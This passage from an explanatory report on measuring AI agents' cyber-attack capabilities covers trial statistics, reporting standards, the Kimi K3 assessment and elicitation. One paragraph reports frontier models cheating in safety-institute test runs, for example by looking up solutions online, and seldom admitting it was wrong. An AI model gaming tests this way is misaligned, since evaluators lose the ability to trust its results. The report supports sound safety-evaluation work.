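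There is less direct evidence for shared training data. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on newer browser flaws, which fits this explanation, but those flaws may also be harder. Anaconda, a software company, reports that Astra scored 39% on them with about 75,000 output tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11% with nearly twice as many. A smaller token budget therefore doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score, which could reflect a lack of either knowledge or skill.

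A newer model usually has both more recent training data and more skill, so its success doesn't show which of these two explanations is right. Zero Energy is some evidence for skill, because the network had no planted route and so no published solution to memorise. But the models still needed a lot of general knowledge about how such networks work.

To tell whether agents fail because they lack an idea or because the target is simply hard, an evaluator could run each agent under four conditions: the original setup, a budget several times larger, a hint that supplies one fact, and a placebo message. If the larger budget is enough, the agent can find the fact by itself and just needed a longer attempt. If only the hint works, the agent probably lacks the idea. If neither works, the evaluator should look for a second obstacle later in the task. Running two agents ten times per condition would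 take 80 trials, or about $800 per target at the $10 average for AISI's long attempts, plus the cost of the larger budgets.

The tenth challenge in the test by Wiz Research and Irregular, where all three agents kept attacking the site and never searched the public code history, would be a good candidate. A hint to look beyond the site would show whether they could complete the rest of the challenge. If they succeeded with the hint but failed without it, even with a larger budget or a different prompt and scaffold, the failure would meet the definition of a shared blind spot.

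For most shared failures, it makes sense to test changes to the tools and prompt first, because they take little effort and can help every agent at once. The next things to test are a larger budget and access to earlier logs. Evaluators should be slow to blame the models' training, since the three agents in that example would have failed in the same way if their shared prompt had told them to stay on the site.

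## Reporting the result and judging what it supports

The same agent can fail or succeed on a target depending on its hints, tools and budget, so a score means little unless the report describes them. Many published evaluations omit such details. Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. Only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on, and 18.4% of all full texts gave the date of the evaluation. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

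### What a report has to contain

| What to report | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, reasoning effort and date | Providers can serve the same model with different abilities |
| Whether safeguards were on | A refusal can look like inability |
| Information, tools and internet access | A login token or a description can multiply the score |
| Scaffold, and the tuning each model got | A model in an unsuitable scaffold looks weak |
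| Budget per trial, and the score at smaller budgets | A score that was still rising is only a lower bound |
| Successes and valid trials for each agent on each target | Averages hide which targets an agent never solves |
| Proof that each target works | Nobody can learn much from a failure on a broken target |
| An interval that treats the targets as the sample | Repeated trials on one target are not independent evidence about others |

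Most of this is already in the evaluator's logs. AISI reported the main settings for its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models in a single caption, which lists 70 tasks, five attempts at each, and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's graph of progress on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, shows the number of completed steps at every token budget. AISI also gives the number of runs behind each line, and for three of the models that number falls from 15 to 5 beyond 10 million tokens. The graph's shaded bands span the worst run to the best, so a band can narrow just because fewer runs are left.

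Some details, such as working exploits, are too sensitive to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends giving such details to an independent third party and including a statement from that party in the report. An evaluator can also publish the count for each target and keep the exploits private.

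### Why 200 trials on 40 targets are not 200 observations

Suppose an agent gets five trials on each of 40 targets and succeeds in 80 of the 200, or 40%. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 points either way.

But suppose the agent always succeeds on 16 of the targets and never on the other 24. One trial per target would have given the same result, so the other 160 trials added no information. The evaluator effectively has 40 observations, so the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 40), or 7.7 points, and the interval is about 15 points either way.

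Most cases fall between these extremes. With m trials per target, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two trials on the same target. It is 0 if all targets are equally hard and 1 if each target always gives the same result. The table applies this to the uniform, spread and split target sets used earlier to illustrate pass@k, all with an average success rate of 40%.

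| Target set | ρ | Worth how many independent trials | 95% interval for similar targets | 95% interval for these 40 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 200 | ±7 points | ±7 points |
| Spread | 0.5 | 67 | ±12 points | ±5 points |
| Split | 1 | 40 | ±15 points | 0 |

The last two columns correspond to different quantities, which NIST's *New Report*, an introduction to the statistical guide NIST AI 800-3, calls "generalized accuracy" (how well a model would do on the wider population of similar items) and "benchmark accuracy" (how well it does on the items in the test). If only these 40 targets matter, their selection adds no uncertainty, and the interval has to cover only random variation between trials on the same target. The simple calculation with 200 observations gives ±7 points in every row. Unless all targets are equally hard, that interval is too narrow for the wider population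 of similar targets and too wide for these 40.

In PenForge's 200 trials on CVE-Bench, all 41 successes came from 12 targets. Treating the trials as independent gives a success rate of 20.5%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. Accounting for repeated trials on the same target widens the interval to between 10 and 12 points either way. The published totals don't show how the successes were divided among the 12 targets, but every possible division gives an interval in that range. The 200 trials therefore provide about as much information as 45 to 63 independent ones.

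To get the correct standard error, the evaluator calculates the success rate for each target, then divides the standard deviation of those 40 rates by √40. For its time horizons, AISI instead resampled tasks and runs a thousand times and looked at how much the estimate varied. NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each item. This model gives narrower intervals and can help find faulty items, but it requires more assumptions, and NIST demonstrated it on question-and-answer benchmarks, not on agents.

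Running more trials on the same targets soon stops narrowing the interval for similar targets. In the spread set, even unlimited trials on the same 40 targets would narrow it only as much as 80 independent trials, so adding targets helps more.

When two agents attempt the same targets, the evaluator should calculate the difference between them target by target. Suppose each agent solves half of 40 targets in one trial, and the correlation between their results is 0.6. The interval for the difference is 14 percentage points either way, compared with 22 if the evaluator treats the two sets of results as unrelated. It is therefore easier to tell which agent is better when they tend to fail on the same targets.

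None of these intervals can correct for an unrepresentative set of targets. An interval from CVE-Bench, for example, applies only to critical flaws in free web applications.

### What published guidance asks for

CAISI released its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The voluntary guidance covers evaluations of both models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recognises that results vary with both the model's randomness and the choice of test items. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item, describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and asks evaluators to qualify their claims.

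The Princeton researchers want firmer requirements that make repeated runs a basic part of any protocol and have evaluators report how much each task's results vary between runs. They consider it less of a problem if an agent always fails the same tasks, because a developer can identify and fix those failures.

The July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more specific about records. It recommends that evaluators document the provider, the reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on and any attempts to bypass them. It also recommends that they keep full logs and report an interval of whatever type they choose. It does not cover how to interpret the results.

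McCaslin and colleagues' standard goes further on interpretation. They ask evaluators to report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether they decided this before testing. They also ask for any notable disagreement about what the results mean. They wrote the standard for chemical and biological tests but think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. For example, an evaluator could state in advance that one genuine exploit within 50 million tokens would refute the claim that the agent can't exploit browser flaws.

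### The assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot AI planned to make the weights public. They described the results as preliminary.

| Item | What the assessment gives |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off for the American closed models; Kimi K3's own did not stop it from attempting attacks |
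| Scaffold and tuning | Nothing |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones; nothing for ExploitBench |
| Trials | Ten on The Last Ones; nothing for ExploitBench |
| Results by target | Only the number of the 41 ExploitBench flaws on which each level was reached |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for ExploitBench scores and overall capability |
| Limits of the simulated network | No active defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts, and a planned route for the attack |

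The main finding holds despite the gaps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% on average for the leading American models. Kimi K3 did not run its own code on any of the 41 flaws. If these are a fair sample of similar flaws, its average success rate across them in that setup is below about 7%, even if it had only one trial per flaw. Its success rate on any single flaw could be higher.

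The gaps matter more for other questions. The evaluators ran only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and a reader can't tell whether they adapted a scaffold to it as carefully as they did for other models. The assessment gives only totals, so a reader also can't tell whether Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, the next-best open model, got stuck on the same flaws.

The success rate on The Last Ones is also imprecise, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The strongest models solved it in six and seven of ten attempts, and the gap between one and six could, just barely, be due to chance. The average number of completed steps is better evidence of a difference because it also counts steps completed in failed attempts.

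UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial network access. They do not claim that it cannot do anything harder, and their evidence would not support that claim.

### Three claims that need different evidence

One genuine success is enough to support the claim **"this agent can"**, but someone has to check that it was genuine. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's test runs, for example by looking up solutions online. Asking the model is not a reliable check, because the models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of the cases. Even a genuine success shows only what the agent can do under test conditions. AISI cautions that its results do not show how well models would perform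 against defended company systems.

The claim **"this agent did not succeed under these conditions"** requires a working target, a full description of the conditions and the number of valid trials, from which a reader can calculate the upper limit on the success rate. Later results don't make it false. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had not completed Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network. By mid-May a newer version had completed it in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI's April statement was still correct, but the May result would have contradicted a claim that the model couldn't complete the network.

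Failed trials, however many, cannot prove that no attacker could succeed with this model. That claim covers every scaffold, tool and budget, including scaffolds and tools nobody has built yet. It also covers further training and attackers who step in when the agent gets stuck, which the tests exclude by design.

An evaluator can still make a case for it by showing that the agent fails by a wide margin. On ExploitBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 got further than Claude Haiku 4.5 before failing. The case is stronger for Haiku because an attacker would have to do far more of the work to succeed with it. The case would be stronger still if the score had stopped rising well below the token limit and the agent failed even with hints about the hardest steps. It also needs an expiry date, since scaffolds and tools keep improving.

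### How much elicitation is enough

Evaluators disagree about how hard to try to get a model to succeed. Some think a test should match what likely attackers would do. A criminal group that scans thousands of websites may not spend weeks tuning a scaffold, and a score that only a specialist team could reach would exaggerate the risk from that group. The international network similarly defines elicitation as bringing out capabilities at a level relevant to what is being measured, which is not always the maximum.

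The other view is that evaluators should look for the most an agent can do, because the most capable attacker may do the most damage and attackers have more time than evaluators. A scaffold that takes an expert months to build can spread to everyone else within days. Evaluators who try to match attackers have to guess what they will be able to do later, and the guess can be badly wrong. For example, a specialised scaffold nearly doubled GLM-5.2's score on CVE-Bench. Safety also limits how closely a test can match attackers' conditions, as AISI found when it restricted its agents' internet access.

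AI companies address the question in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, including whether the company gives reasons to believe its elicitation matches what attackers could do. On that criterion, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. Most companies also did poorly on tracking outside changes that raise the risk, such as the falling cost of elicitation. The scores are for the written frameworks and don't measure how the companies actually test.

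Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says it is too early to specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is low. Its passage on biological and chemical weapons focuses on teams that real attackers could realistically have, including well-funded ones. This is closer to matching attackers, though the attackers in question are strong. By contrast, a framework in a document from METR (2025) requires both state-of-the-art elicitation, to avoid underestimating the model, and a safety margin.

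A buffer can partly reconcile the two views. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how developers choose a buffer, measured in months or in training compute, and look for test results that would show the model is still that far from the dangerous level. The buffer has to be generous. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February, a six-month buffer would have to allow for time horizons more than doubling, plus any gains from better scaffolds. Newer models have since outpaced that estimate.

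How hard evaluators should try to raise a model's score depends on whether the developer can restrict access after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can test what likely attackers could do with it, watch for misuse and restrict access when better scaffolds appear. For a model like Kimi K3, which can't be recalled once its weights are published, evaluators should look for the maximum score and add a margin for better scaffolds in the future. Publishing scores from both a simple scaffold and the best one they found would make the report useful to readers concerned about different attackers.

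### When several agents fail on the same target

Five agents failing would be much better evidence that a target is out of reach than one agent failing if the failures were independent. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an attacker using current models could reach the target, and that if so, each agent would succeed in the test 20% of the time. The chance that the target is within reach would fall to 25% after five independent failures and to about 1% after 20.

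Now suppose that, if the target is within reach, there is also a 60% chance that the test lacks something every agent needs, such as a browser. Five failures then lower the 50% chance that the target is within reach to only 42%, and 20 failures lower it to 38%. Running more agents in the same setup cannot bring it below 37.5%, because they would all fail if the test lacked something they needed.

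A target that several agents fail to solve may still be solvable. A later agent solved nearly all of the CVE-Bench targets that four earlier agents had failed to solve. Shared failure would be stronger evidence that a target is hard if the agents had different scaffolds, tools and budgets, and if some had help from an expert. Even then, one model's failure is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with another model.

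Defenders take a particular risk when they leave a flaw unpatched because every agent has missed it. Someone has often already exploited a known vulnerability, and human attackers still can. The protection could also disappear suddenly if the agents all lack the same tool or fact, because one new tool or published write-up could help all of them at once. Agents that fail for unrelated reasons will probably start succeeding at different times. Defenders who use similar agents to check their own systems may get no warning, because those agents could miss the flaw too.

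Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window" before today's most advanced cyber capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. Test results can help a defender decide which patches to install first. A flaw that agents already exploit reliably should be patched before one that they all miss, but both need patching.
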